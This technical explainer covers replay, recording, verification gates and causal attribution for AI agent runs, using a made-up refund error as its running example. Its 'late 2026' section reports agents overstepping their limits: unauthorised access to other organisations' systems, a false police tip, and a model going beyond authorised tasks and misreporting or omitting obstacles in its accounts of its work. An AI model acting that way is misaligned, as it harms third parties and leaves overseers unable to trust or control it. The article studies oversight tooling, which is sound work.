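# Replay, verification gates and trust scores for AI agent actions and generated code

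## What an agent run is and where it can be checked

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads an instruction, calls software tools, reads the results and continues until it has finished the task. Companies use agents to answer customers, change database records, run commands and write code. Agents take these steps faster than people can check each one, so engineers use automatic checks. Replay reconstructs a past run from a stored record. A gate allows or blocks a proposed action before it takes effect. A trust score is a number or level indicating how far people should rely on an output, a code change or a component such as a tool.

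### The agent loop

A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from the first instruction to the last action. It goes roughly like this:

1. An ordinary program sends the model an instruction, together with a list of the available tools and the arguments each one takes.
2. The model replies, either with an answer for the user or with a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named operation with given arguments.
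3. The program reads the tool call and runs the operation.
4. The program adds the result to the text that the model has seen so far and sends everything back.
5. The model replies again, and the cycle repeats until a reply contains no further tool call.

The model only produces text, and the surrounding program performs actions such as moving money or deleting files. Ordinary code has control between the model's request and the action, and this is where verification gates go.

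Running an agent a second time often gives a different run. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool for recording and replaying agents, and uses the word "boundary" for each point where a rerun can diverge, which can be a model call, a tool call or a decision about the next step. A model can give different replies to the same input even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. Tools may read data that has changed since the last run, and a retry changes the number of steps. An engineer investigating a failure therefore can't count on reproducing it by rerunning the agent, and needs a trace, the stored record of a run's model calls, tool calls, results and decisions.

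### A refund that goes wrong

In a made-up case, a customer asks for a $40 refund on order 8841. The agent has a tool for paying refunds, and the model calls `refund(amount=8841)`, putting the order number in the amount field. The call is well formed and passes the tool's checks that the amount is present and positive, so the tool pays out $8,841. The tool returns "success" with no error message, and the agent tells the customer that the refund is on its way.

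The case is invented but plausible. One of the six incidents in Chawla and Koul's benchmark is a refund whose amount was set to an order identifier. They classify the incidents mainly as missing or weak checks before acting, a category from an earlier study of how multi-agent systems fail. Their agents are small and the model replies are simulated, so the benchmark shows what such a failure looks like but not how common it is.

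A recorder would not have stopped the payment, but it would have kept the customer's message, the model's reply, the call with its argument, the tool's result and the final message. From that trace, an engineer can see that the wrong number came from the model's reply, not from the tool or the database. The engineer can also use the trace as a test case by sending the same bad call to a corrected tool and checking whether the tool refuses it.

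A gate could have stopped the payment, depending on its rule and the information it received. Chawla and Koul's fix for their refund incident is a flat cap on the amount. A $500 cap would block a refund of $8,841, but not the same mix-up on order 312, which would refund $312 instead of $40. Comparing the amount with what the customer paid would catch both errors, but the call `refund(amount=8841)` doesn't include the order number. The gate would need to get that number from an added tool argument or from elsewhere in the run. Even with that comparison, the gate would allow a $40 refund to a customer who had no right to one.

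A score could be used in two places. First, another model could rate how well the proposed call matches the customer's request and return, say, 0.1 out of 1. This score doesn't block the call by itself, but it becomes part of a gate once someone decides that any call scoring below 0.5 goes to a person. Second, the refund tool's code, which accepted any positive number, could have been scored when a programmer or a coding agent first proposed it. A low score might have prompted a reviewer to ask for a limit before customers used the tool.

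### Counting a check's mistakes

Every check makes mistakes in both directions, and the usual words for them come from medical testing, where "positive" means that the alarm went off. A false positive is a harmless action or a correct change that the check blocks. A false negative is a harmful action or a faulty change that it lets through. Suppose a gate sees 1,000 refund calls in a month, and 20 of them are wrong:

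| | Refund was wrong | Refund was correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate blocked it | 15 | 35 (false positives) | 50 |
| Gate allowed it | 5 (false negatives) | 945 | 950 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of blocked calls that were wrong, 15 of 50, or 30%. Recall is the share of wrong calls that the gate blocked, 15 of 20, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of correct calls that the gate blocked, 35 of 980, or about 3.6%. People confuse this rate with one minus precision, which is the share of blocked calls that were correct, here 70%.

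Plain accuracy is nearly useless for this purpose, because a gate that blocks nothing gets 980 of 1,000 calls right, while the gate in the table gets 960.

Precision also depends on how rare the bad cases are. Write *b* for the share of calls that are wrong, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate. Then

precision = *r·b* / (*r·b* + *f·*(1 − *b*)).

The table's numbers give a precision of 30%. If the agent improves so that only 2 calls in 1,000 are wrong, and the gate does not change, precision drops to about 4%, meaning that about 24 of every 25 alarms are false. Precision measured on a test set in which half the cases are bad is therefore a poor guide to precision in a live system in which almost none are.

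False positives also accumulate over a run. If the mistakes are independent, which they may not be, an agent that takes fifty harmless steps, each with a 3.6% chance of being wrongly blocked, has about an 84% chance of at least one wrong block. If a person is asked about every block, they get a lot of pointless questions. The discussion of model-based approval covers how often people simply click yes.

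Recall is harder to measure than precision, which requires checking only the 50 blocked calls. To measure recall, someone must also check the 950 allowed calls to find the 5 errors the gate missed. Another way to estimate recall is to plant known errors and count how many the gate catches, but planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

### Sandboxes and irreversible actions

How much harm a false negative does depends on whether anyone can undo the action. An action is reversible if someone can easily restore the earlier state, for example by bringing back the previous version of an edited file. It is irreversible if nobody can, as with a sent email. The same command can be either, since a deleted file can be restored only if there is a backup.

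Most of the incidents in Chawla and Koul's benchmark are hard to undo. The company can ask for the $8,841 refund back but may not get it. In another incident, the agent sells 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000, when the request was for about $1,000. The owner can buy the shares back, but at whatever the price is by then. The other incidents are an invoice in the wrong currency, an email to far too many people, a payout to a substituted account and the deletion of a production file, which a live service depends on.

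For reversible actions it can be enough to record everything and repair the damage afterwards. For irreversible ones the check has to come first.

A sandbox is an environment that limits what an agent's actions can reach. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the sandbox the company uses internally for its coding agent, Codex. The sandbox settings determine where Codex can write, whether it can reach the network and which paths remain protected. A separate approval policy determines when Codex has to ask for permission, for instance before it does something outside the sandbox. The user can approve that action once or approve actions of that type for the session. Network rules allow expected destinations, block certain others and require approval for unfamiliar ones.

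A sandbox, unlike a gate, doesn't judge individual actions. It contains the damage from an agent's mistakes, unless the sandbox fails. This suits coding agents well, because they can do most of their work on a copy. It suits the refund agent much less, because its job is to pay out real money, which it can't do without access to the payment system. Engineers can test such an agent against a fake payment system, but in live use they have to rely on gates.

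OpenAI also logs user prompts, approval decisions, tool results and network decisions, because ordinary security logs show that a process started or a file changed but not why. The post is good evidence of what one large developer thinks necessary, but it doesn't show how well the set-up works, since it gives no counts of actions wrongly allowed or wrongly blocked.

### How code changes get checked

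Much of what agents produce is code, and software teams had a routine for checking code long before agents. A team keeps its code in a repository, a shared store that holds every earlier version. To change the code, someone prepares a diff, the exact lines to add and remove, and submits it as a pull request, a proposal that others can inspect and discuss. If they accept it, they merge it into the main version. Deployment, which releases the new version to users, comes next and sometimes starts automatically.

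Continuous integration, or CI, is the set of automated builds and tests that run on each proposed change. If a programmer or coding agent proposes a diff that adds a limit to the refund tool, CI builds the program and runs the tests, one of which might call `refund(amount=8841)` and check that the tool refuses it. Many teams set up the repository so that nobody can merge a pull request whose tests fail, which makes CI a gate on merging.

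Its errors fit the same table. A false negative is a faulty change that passes every test, which happens easily when no test covers the fault. A false positive is a correct change that fails a test. A common cause is a flaky test, which can pass or fail on the same code depending on timing, execution order or other chance conditions. Tests of agents are especially likely to be flaky because the model's replies vary. To avoid this, Chawla and Koul propose storing the trace of an incident in the repository next to a test and taking the model's replies from that trace every time the test runs.

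A pull request is easy to reverse before the merge, because the main version hasn't changed and the team can just close the proposal. After deployment, the team can restore the old code in minutes, but that doesn't undo any refunds the bad code has paid out. The merge is therefore a natural place for a careful check, but also a bottleneck now that agents have increased the amount of code waiting to be merged.

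### Why the matter is pressing in late 2026

In 2026, the leading AI companies reported that their own agents had acted without permission on systems belonging to others. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI's agents compromised production systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity only on 19 July. Anthropic then reviewed the transcripts of its own security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. Anthropic could find these cases because it had stored the transcripts, but only after the fact.

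In October Anthropic disclosed more cases, including one in which a model sent a false homicide tip to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July (Geo News, *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents*, 2026). The model's instructions prohibited creating accounts and submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly prohibit submitting forms. Little came of the tip because the police flagged it as spam. But a trace is useful only once someone reads it, and the police objected to a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip.

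Anthropic has since named two recurring problems in its security incidents. The model was willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task, and it tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. The second problem seems especially serious for anyone who hopes the agent will restrain itself, because an agent that mistakes a live system for an exercise has no reason to hold back.

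It's less clear how fast the problem is growing. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks reported incidents, counted 11.3 a day in the thirty days to 7 August, against an earlier peak of 10.5 in March, Hindustan Times reports. Closer press attention could account for some of the rise in reports. Some cases also come from outside laboratories' tests. In November, Meta employees complained in internal posts, which Reuters reviewed, about unprompted actions by the company's Muse agent, and one said it had read private messages; Meta called such cases isolated, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*.

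Better models have not reliably fixed this. In September OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope. Later that month it shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI also briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access, which amounts to a tighter sandbox.

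The release Bloomberg describes is GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out on 17 November. According to passages from OpenAI's safety document that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model is about level with GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. For anyone checking agents, this matters at least as much as scope. The refund agent told its customer that all was well, and anyone who had only that message would have believed it, so the record of a run has to come from the program around the model rather than from the model's own account.

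## Recording a run so that it can be replayed

The program around the model passes along every request and reply, so it can store them all. To replay a run, an engineer runs the agent's ordinary code again, and the program returns the stored model replies and tool results instead of making new calls, as a live rerun would. A replay trace has to hold more than a log meant for reading, because the code can't continue from a summary of the model's reply.

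### Why a live rerun differs

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and at temperature zero the server picks the token with the highest score. Identical scores would give identical text, but computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. A forum post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives an extreme example: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, because 0.1 is too small to register next to 10²⁰, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. The differences inside a model are far smaller, but when two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the server picks. Every later token depends on that choice, which in an agent may be between two tool calls.

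Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argued in September 2025 that the main cause is the load on the server (quoted in Willison, 2025). Servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. Many engineers had blamed parallel hardware. A graphics chip runs many threads at once, and if they all add to a shared total, the order of the additions depends on which thread finishes first. In the same quoted passages, the lab points out that a typical pass through a model usually contains no such addition.

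LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that batch size affects how kernels, the low-level routines that do the calculations, split a long sum into blocks, which changes the order of addition. The same prompt can therefore get a different reply depending on how many other requests the server is handling. LMSYS says this also happens on servers without graphics chips.

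The lab's remedy is batch invariance, which means that kernels split a sum in the same way whatever the batch size. It released replacement kernels for matrix multiplication, attention and other operations that add up long lists of numbers, and SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, builds on them. These kernels are slower because they have to split the work in one way even when another would be faster, whereas programmers normally tune a kernel to split it differently for small and large batches. Only whoever runs the server can choose to use them, so a company that calls a hosted model has to take what the provider offers.

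Batch invariance also does not control the rest of the agent's environment. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that got a normal response from Wikipedia's server in the original run but a "too many requests" error when they reran the step. Scheduling adds more variation in systems with several agents, because two agents running in parallel can finish in either order, and the second may read what the first has written.

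Luan and colleagues measured the combined effect of these factors by rerunning 536 failed runs of three multi-agent systems on web tasks, three times each, at temperature zero with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A language model judged whether each rerun reproduced the original failure, and 68% did. For 41% of the failures, all three reruns did. If every failure had the same independent 68% chance of recurring, that figure would be about 31%, so some failures must be much more stable than others. Of 162 reruns of 54 initially successful runs, 85 failed.

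Web tasks are probably particularly hard to reproduce because the sites can change between runs. Luan and colleagues also could not rule out that the provider had changed the model behind the same name. Their figures therefore don't separate the effects of arithmetic from those of changes to the sites or the model, but an engineer trying to reproduce a particular failure has to deal with both.

### What the recorder stores

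Luan and colleagues built a recorder called SymTrace, which works roughly like this:

1. The recorder stores the task, the initial state and the configuration.
2. When the agent calls the model, the recorder copies the whole request: the messages in order, the model's settings, the available tools and the expected reply format.
3. The request goes to the model as usual. The recorder copies the reply and returns it to the agent.
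4. For a tool call, it copies the tool's name, the arguments, the result and some details of the execution.
5. It gives each event a place in the observed order and notes which earlier events it depends on.

The result is a bundle S = ⟨T, s₀, c, G, O, R⟩, where T is the task, s₀ the initial state, c the configuration, G a graph of dependencies between events, O the order in which the events occurred, and R the list of boundary records. The bundle needs both G and O. If one agent searches a website while another reads a file, and neither needs the other's result, either order is consistent with G, and only O records which came first in this run.

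Model and tool calls are the obvious boundaries, but an agent's own code can also read the clock, draw a random number or create a new identifier. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) sets rules for these cases in ActiveGraph, a system for building agents. A function must take the time from a recorded event and identifiers from a generator that always produces the same sequence. It may not read files or use the network except through the recorded tool and model calls, and it may not depend on shared data that changes between calls.

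ActiveGraph also makes the log the agent's only source of truth, a design called event sourcing. The program computes the agent's working state by applying every event in the log from the beginning, and nothing may edit that state directly. Each event has an identifier, a type, its content, the component that produced it and a time, and usually a pointer to the event that caused it. An engineer can follow these pointers back from a wrong conclusion to the model call behind it. Nakajima's demonstration run has 671 events, including 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and two executions give byte-identical logs. The demonstration takes all its model and tool responses from stored files, so it shows that replay works in ActiveGraph but not how well the design works in live use.

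During replay, the program has to find the right stored reply for each request. ActiveGraph does this with a hash, a short string that a fixed formula computes from a text and that changes if any character of the text changes. It hashes the whole request: the system message (the standing instructions), the user messages, the model's name, the tool definitions and the required output format. It then stores the model's reply under that hash. If the agent later makes exactly the same request, the hash matches and the program returns the stored reply without calling the model. For tool calls, it stores the result under the tool's name and a hash of the arguments.

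Two identical requests have the same content hash, even if they get different responses. For example, an agent may check the same order twice and find it unpaid the first time and paid the second. SymTrace therefore checks each request's position in the run as well as its content. It first puts each request into a standard form so that differences in layout don't count as changes.

### Keeping secrets out of the trace

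A replayable trace contains whatever was in the prompts, which may include passwords and customers' data. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), a technical report from October, describes how an open-source recorder of the same name handles this. After the run, the recorder scans the stored files for patterns that look like credentials, removes what it finds, scans again and writes a report of what it removed. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's earlier paper from September, also titled *NovaFabric* (2026), evaluated a previous release. After he repaired the scanner's rules, it removed all 14 types of planted credential and left all nine decoys alone.

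The scanner finds only patterns it has rules for. Its documented gaps include passwords, some common kinds of access token and private key, database connection strings and personal data in general. A separate masking step can cover personal data if someone turns it on. The removal report can prove that the scanner removed a particular item, but not that it removed every secret.

NovaFabric stores full prompts and replies at every recording level, even "minimal". Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that this breaks the project's design rule that full capture should be optional. Some of this storage is hard to avoid, because replay can't return a reply that wasn't saved. Removing a secret from a stored request also stops replay from matching it to a new request that contains the secret, unless the program redacts the new request before comparing them.

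### When a request is missing from the trace

Suppose an engineer investigating the $8,841 refund adds a sentence to the agent's instructions and replays the run. The first request now has a different hash, and the trace contains no reply to it. In strict replay, the program stops and reports the first difference. SymTrace does this without searching later in the trace for a possible match. In permissive replay, the program sends the new request to the live model and continues, so the result is partly the old run and partly a new one.

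ActiveGraph loads runs in permissive mode by default. In strict mode, it reruns the agent's functions and compares each new event with the recorded one. A function that breaks the rules by reading the computer's clock will pass permissive replay but fail strict replay, with an error that shows the first event that differs. Nakajima uses strict replay to enforce the rules because nothing checks the code beforehand.

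NovaFabric is strict by default. It also counts a stored reply that the agent never requests as a difference, which catches an agent that skips a step it took in the recorded run.

Permissive replay is riskier when tools are involved. A refund call that isn't in the trace could go to the real payment system and pay the customer again. NovaFabric therefore sorts calls missing from the trace by what they might change, and runs them live only if the engineer has set the matching option. Permissive mode doesn't override replay settings that forbid a call. Permissive replay is useful for trying out a new prompt, but strict replay is the right choice for finding out what the original run did.

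### The conditions for a faithful replay

Luan and colleagues state four conditions under which replay reconstructs the recorded steps faithfully:

1. The task, the initial state, the program code and the configuration stay fixed.
2. The agent's own code is deterministic, so the same state, input and boundary result always lead to the same next step.
3. The trace captures everything that affects the agent's state from outside, including model replies, tool results, other inputs and scheduling decisions.
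4. Replay returns a stored result only after checking the request's position and content, and it separately checks each reconstructed step against a stored hash.

None of these requires a deterministic model, because the model doesn't run during replay. Timing and memory addresses may also differ. In the experiments, every reconstructed step passed its hash check, but the test was fairly easy because in 71% of the cases SymTrace had only two or three steps to reconstruct before the switch to live execution.

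The third condition is the hardest to meet. A replay theorem in *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) shows why. The paper describes a run as a triple (C, T, R), where C is a contract setting out what the agent may do, T is the trace, and R is the replay context, which includes software versions, random seeds and captured inputs. If the triple passes the paper's validity checks, the program executing the steps is deterministic, and every step declares all its inputs, then replaying the events in their recorded order gives the same final result and the same changes to stored data as the original run.

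The proof goes one step at a time, starting from the state fixed by C and R. If the state before a step is the same as in the original run, the inputs match the trace and there are no hidden inputs, then a deterministic program reaches the same next state, and so on to the end. The result depends mostly on its assumptions. Rhodes and Kang construct a case in which a step reads an undeclared input, and the replay differs from the original run even though the trace passes the replay check. No validator can find such an input from the trace alone.

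This can easily happen in ordinary code. Say the refund agent converts currencies with a helper function that fetches the exchange rate from a website, and the recorder isn't set up to capture that request. The trace looks complete, but a replay next week fetches a new rate and computes a different amount.

Replaying a stored result also doesn't repeat the tool's effects on the outside world. If the trace contains "refund paid", the agent reads those words again and no money moves. Engineers usually want this, but it causes a problem if the replay later switches to live calls and the agent looks for a record that the tool didn't create this time. Luan and colleagues' guarantee covers such a continuation only if someone has reset or restored the outside system, or if the earlier steps made no lasting change that the later ones need.

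### NovaFabric's five modes

The word "replay" covers everything from reading a trace to executing the agent again, so a claim that a run is replayable means little without the mode. NovaFabric has five:

| Mode | Executes the recorded command again? | What it guarantees | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic | No | Read-only inspection, available for every trace | Works today |
| Semantic | No | A score for the recorded replies by similarity of text, not of meaning | Works today |
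| Exact | No | A report on whether the run qualifies for exact reproduction, with a fixed environment and a random seed on every call | Works today |
| Mocked | Yes | Model replies and certain tool results come from the trace, and any difference stops the replay by default | Works today |
| Intervention | Yes | A what-if run: substituted model replies reach the agent, but substituted tool results change only the output record | Experimental |

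The project assigned the maturity labels itself. The names of the replay modes have also changed meaning. In Seyedkazemi Ardebili's September paper, exact mode executed the run again with the same model, while semantic mode could use a different model and compared the replies by meaning. In the October report, neither mode executes anything, so anyone who reads that a run "passed exact replay" needs to know which release was used.

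Mocked mode comes closest to what an engineer would expect from replay. In the September evaluation, it made no live model calls in any of ten scenarios, but only two of the ten workloads that used tools ran to completion. The release tested in September replaced the model's replies but left the tools live. The October release also takes results from the trace for tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools, and for Python tools that a programmer has declared. Seyedkazemi Ardebili hasn't yet repeated the evaluation with these changes, so it's still unknown how often NovaFabric can replay a tool-using agent from start to finish.

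The recording level can also prevent replay. At the default level, NovaFabric keeps only a hash of the results of declared Python tools, and the results can't be recovered from the hash. Engineers can replay a run that uses these tools only if they chose a fuller level before it started.

### Showing that nobody has changed the record

If the refund customer complains to a regulator, the company may want to show the trace as evidence. But whoever runs the database could have changed 8841 to 40 beforehand. NovaFabric has three defences against this, and each proves something different.

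The first is a digital signature. NovaFabric computes a hash of every file in the record, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the files haven't changed since they were signed. A valid signature proves that somebody with the secret key signed exactly this record, but it doesn't prove who that was. Somebody the checker trusts has to vouch that the key belongs to the company, and NovaFabric reports separately how strong the evidence for this is.

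To date a record, NovaFabric can obtain a timestamp from an outside service, which signs a hash together with the time. If the checker trusts the service, the timestamp proves that the sealed record existed by then, but it doesn't show when the run took place. Anyone can set up a timestamp service and sign any date, so NovaFabric marks a timestamp as "unanchored" when the checker has supplied no trusted authority to test it against.

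Unlike either of these, an append-only log reveals that a whole record has gone missing, if the record was ever in it. The log combines the hashes of its entries in pairs, then does the same with the results until a single root hash remains. Removing, changing or reordering any entry changes the root, so an auditor who kept an earlier root can detect that someone has rewritten the history since. A dishonest operator could still show two auditors different histories, each internally consistent. Independent witnesses who sign each new root make that harder, though NovaFabric's implementation of this is experimental.

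All three checks can pass on a false record. As Seyedkazemi Ardebili points out, whoever holds the signing key can sign an invented trace, and no later check will detect it. A run that nobody recorded leaves no gap in the log. The checks also don't show whether the refund was right or whether the rules that allowed it were sensible.

The tests so far are modest. NovaFabric's verifier rejected all three kinds of tampering that Seyedkazemi Ardebili tried. Rhodes and Kang ran 10,000 trials with altered traces and another 10,000 with changes that bypassed the gate. Their validator caught every case and rejected no genuine trace in the control set, but they point out that the design guarantees this result unless an attacker breaks the signatures or hashes. Programming mistakes may be the more practical worry. Until a recent release, NovaFabric could accept some timestamps whose signatures it had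 been unable to verify. By September, no outside party had tried its procedure for independent verification.

### What recording costs and what it misses

NovaFabric's full recording adds about 4.6 seconds to a run on average, and this delay stays about the same as the workload grows. Part of it comes from loading software libraries to intercept their calls, whether or not the agent uses them. Each intercepted call adds roughly half a millisecond, so fifty calls add less than 30 milliseconds. The total delay is hardly noticeable in a ten-minute agent run but long for a short command.

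Rhodes and Kang measured about 2.7 milliseconds of overhead per run for their prototype, which includes a gate as well as a recorder. That added 66% to a single tool call that took 4.1 milliseconds, and 4.4% to a batch of fifty parallel calls. The percentage would be much smaller in a real agent, because a large model can't reply in 4.1 milliseconds. The prototype also ran on a single machine.

Storage depends mainly on the captured inputs. In Rhodes and Kang's prototype, a compressed trace of eight events takes about 1.1 kilobytes, so 10,000 runs a day kept for thirty days take 330 megabytes. That excludes model prompts, documents and tool results, which they expect to add ten to a hundred times as much for an agent that reads long texts. The month's storage would then be about 3 to 33 gigabytes, which is still cheap.

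The gaps in the record seem to me a bigger problem than its cost would be for most teams.

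## What replay is used for

How much a gap in the trace matters depends on why the engineer is replaying the run. To test a repaired refund tool, she needs little more than the bad call, but to find out why the model made that call, she needs everything the model had read. Companies can also test new rules on old traces, and some researchers want to turn a successful run into a procedure that hardly needs a model. These uses differ mainly in which parts of the run come from the trace and which run again.

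### Testing a repair against the old failure

A regression test checks that a fixed fault doesn't come back. Replaying the whole $8,841 run from the trace can't test the refund tool this way, because the program returns the "success" recorded in the trace whatever the repaired tool would do. A live rerun may not test the repair either, because the model may put the right amount in the field this time, and then the tool never receives the bad call.

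Chawla and Koul solve this with cut-point replay, which takes some boundaries from the trace and runs the others live. Their tool, Chronicle, numbers each crossing of a boundary, so the first and second model calls are `agent[1]` and `agent[2]`. A test for the refund would go like this:

1. The engineer marks `agent[1]` as recorded, and the refund tool and `agent[2]` as live.
2. The agent's code requests its first model reply, and Chronicle returns the stored one, `refund(amount=8841)`.
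3. The code passes this call to the current refund tool, which now has a cap.
4. The tool refuses, and the second model call runs with the refusal in its input.
5. An assertion, a line of test code stating what must be true, checks that the tool refused.

The test should fail on the old tool, pass on the repaired one, and still pass after a harmless edit, such as new wording in the tool's message. Chawla and Koul's tests gave these results for all six incidents and were unaffected by 30 unrelated rewordings. For comparison, the researchers tried full stubbing, in which every boundary returns its stored result. Those tests failed on the old tool, the repaired tool and the harmless edit, because the stored unsafe result came back each time.

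They then made 192 mutants of the repaired tools. A mutant is a copy of a program with one small deliberate change, such as > in place of ≥, and a test "kills" it if the change alters the test's verdict. Cut-point tests killed 51 mutants. Full stubbing killed none, because it never runs the tool.

No test built from these recordings could have killed 110 of the 141 survivors. Some of the 110 change lines that don't run on the recorded call, and others change the guard without changing its result for that call. For example, if a mutant raised the refund cap from $500 to $5,000, the tool would still refuse $8,841 and the test would still pass, but a wrong refund of $4,000 would now go through. The other 31 survivors changed only details that the assertion ignores, such as a status label. The tests therefore killed 62% of the 82 mutants that changed behaviour on the recorded input, and no survivor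 let the recorded unsafe action through.

A test built from an incident has only one input. The engineer has to add others, such as a $312 refund that a $500 cap lets through.

The benchmark is also easy. Chawla and Koul built the incidents and wrote the guards and assertions alongside them. Each agent has only three steps, without loops or retries, and a fixed program replaces the model. The results show that the mechanism works, but not how many faults it would catch in a company's own agents.

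In these tests, `agent[2]` runs live, which is free and repeatable because a fixed program stands in for the model. With a hosted model, it would be a paid call, and the text would vary between runs. The engineer could instead take `agent[2]` from the trace as well. The agent would then tell the customer that the refund is on its way just after the tool has refused it, which is harmless if the assertion checks only the tool.

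Chronicle allows this mismatch because it finds stored replies by boundary name and count. The replay stops with an error if a recorded boundary comes up more or fewer times than in the original run, but it does not detect a change of order that keeps the counts the same. Live tools still take real actions during a test, so Chawla and Koul advise pointing destructive ones at a sandbox.

Recording in memory adds a median of 23 microseconds per crossing, or 0.008% of a model call that takes 300 milliseconds. Chawla and Koul also timed a small real model on a laptop, where calls averaged 3,136 milliseconds with recording and 3,045 without. That difference is well within the normal variation between calls.

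### Finding the step that caused a failure

The step that does the damage often carries out an earlier decision. Suppose a customer's message contains a prompt injection (text planted so that the model will treat it as an instruction), and the model decides to pay a full refund. The payment comes a step later, so fixing only the payment step would leave the cause in place. Language models are poor at identifying the step that caused a failure by reading the trace. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that the best accuracy on Who&When, a benchmark of failed multi-agent runs, is about 14%.

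Shah's method changes one step and measures how the outcome changes:

1. The program restores exactly what the model had in its input at that step, keeping all earlier steps as they were.
2. It calls the same model again and lets the agent continue live to the end.
3. It repeats this many times and counts how often the run ends badly.
4. It compares that share with the recorded outcome and computes a confidence interval for the difference.

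The repetition is necessary because one good continuation might be luck, whereas fifty give an estimate of how much depended on that step.

The results can make an earlier call look as responsible for a failure as the call that caused it. Suppose the refund agent makes three model calls: one to look up the order, one to write the refund call and one to write the message to the customer. Suppose the model also puts the order number in the amount field 30% of the time. The recorded run ended in a bad refund. If the program redraws the second call, only about 30% of the continuations do. Redrawing the first call, the lookup, also gives about 30%, because the agent then makes the second call again too. Redrawing the third changes nothing, because the money has already been sent.

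Shah's remedy is to blame the latest step whose effect clearly differs from zero, which here is the second call. He calls this step the point of commitment, because deciding again after it no longer rescues the run.

This works only if chance played a part in the failure. If the model obeys the injected text every time, redrawing any step gives the same bad refund and the method finds no cause. The engineer must instead use the tool to edit the earlier messages, replace a tool's result, force a different action or switch to another model from that step on. If the bad refunds stop when she removes the injected text, that is good evidence that the text caused them.

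When a failure requires two mistakes, the effects of redrawing each step separately can add up to more than the effect of redrawing both. Suppose a run fails exactly when steps 1 and 2 both go wrong, and each goes wrong with probability *q* when redrawn. In a failed run, redrawing either step alone lowers the chance of failure from 1 to *q*, an effect of 1 − *q*. Redrawing both lowers it to *q*², an effect of 1 − *q*². With *q* = 0.3, the two separate effects add up to 1.4, while the effect of redrawing both is 0.91.

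To divide the blame properly, Shah uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. It averages what a step contributes when the other step is redrawn and when the other step stays as recorded:

φ = ½[(*q* − *q*²) + (1 − *q*)] = (1 − *q*²)/2.

Each step then gets 0.455, and the two shares add up to the total. In a synthetic test with these values, Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about zero for a third step that had no effect.

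Shah validated the method only on synthetic cases like this one, where he had planted the cause himself. That is a sensible first test, but it doesn't show how often the method would find the right step in a real agent's failure. The method also takes a lot of computation, since fifty continuations from each of twenty steps would mean 1,000 partial runs. Investigators have to mock the tools too, or the continuations could issue hundreds of real refunds.

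### Repairing a run or just trying again

If an engineer changes the agent's instructions, reruns the task and gets the right answer, the change may not be the reason. Luan and colleagues measured how often the original failure recurred in the 536 failed web tasks they had recorded. It recurred 81% of the time when they replayed each run up to the faulty step and continued live, and 68% of the time when they reran the whole task. The difference was about 10 percentage points when the replay covered two or three steps and 26 when it covered at least nine, so replay should be most useful for long runs.

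They then compared six ways of repairing the failures:

| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun from the start without advice | Up to 3 | 6.9% |
| Rerun after telling the agents to look for mistakes in the failed answer | Up to 3 | 4.3% |
| Rerun with advice from a separate critic model | Up to 3 | 3.7% |
| Replay to the last step, then intervene | 1 | 1.3% |
| Replay to a random step, then intervene | 1 | 3.7% |
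| Replay to a suspicious step, then intervene with a specific instruction | 1 | 20.1% |

Advice based on the failed answer did no better than a plain rerun. Even when a plain rerun succeeded, it may not have fixed the original problem. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023, and the agents never obtained the weather records. A rerun produced the accepted answer, 30%, but its output described the figure as based on general historical patterns. Reruns can also fail where the first run succeeded, as happened at least once for 39 of the 54 initially successful runs.

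The successful method looks for symptoms in the trace. Fixed rules and a judge model check each completed step for signs that it breaks a constraint, repeats earlier work without progress, ignores an unresolved error or contradicts the agents' plan. Once a step's suspicion score passes a threshold, SymTrace reconstructs the run up to that step, adds an instruction suited to the symptom and continues live. An agent stuck in a loop, for example, would be told to choose an action that makes progress.

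Repairing 20% of failures with one attempt is much better than repairing 7% with three, and the difference in attempts can't explain the gap because it favoured the reruns. The cause is unclear because Luan and colleagues, as they acknowledge, didn't test the choice of step and the instruction separately. Redrawing the suspicious step without any instruction, as in Shah's method, would show how much of the gain comes from trying again at the right step. All the runs used one model on web tasks, and about four in five failures remained unrepaired.

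### Deciding old proposals again under new rules

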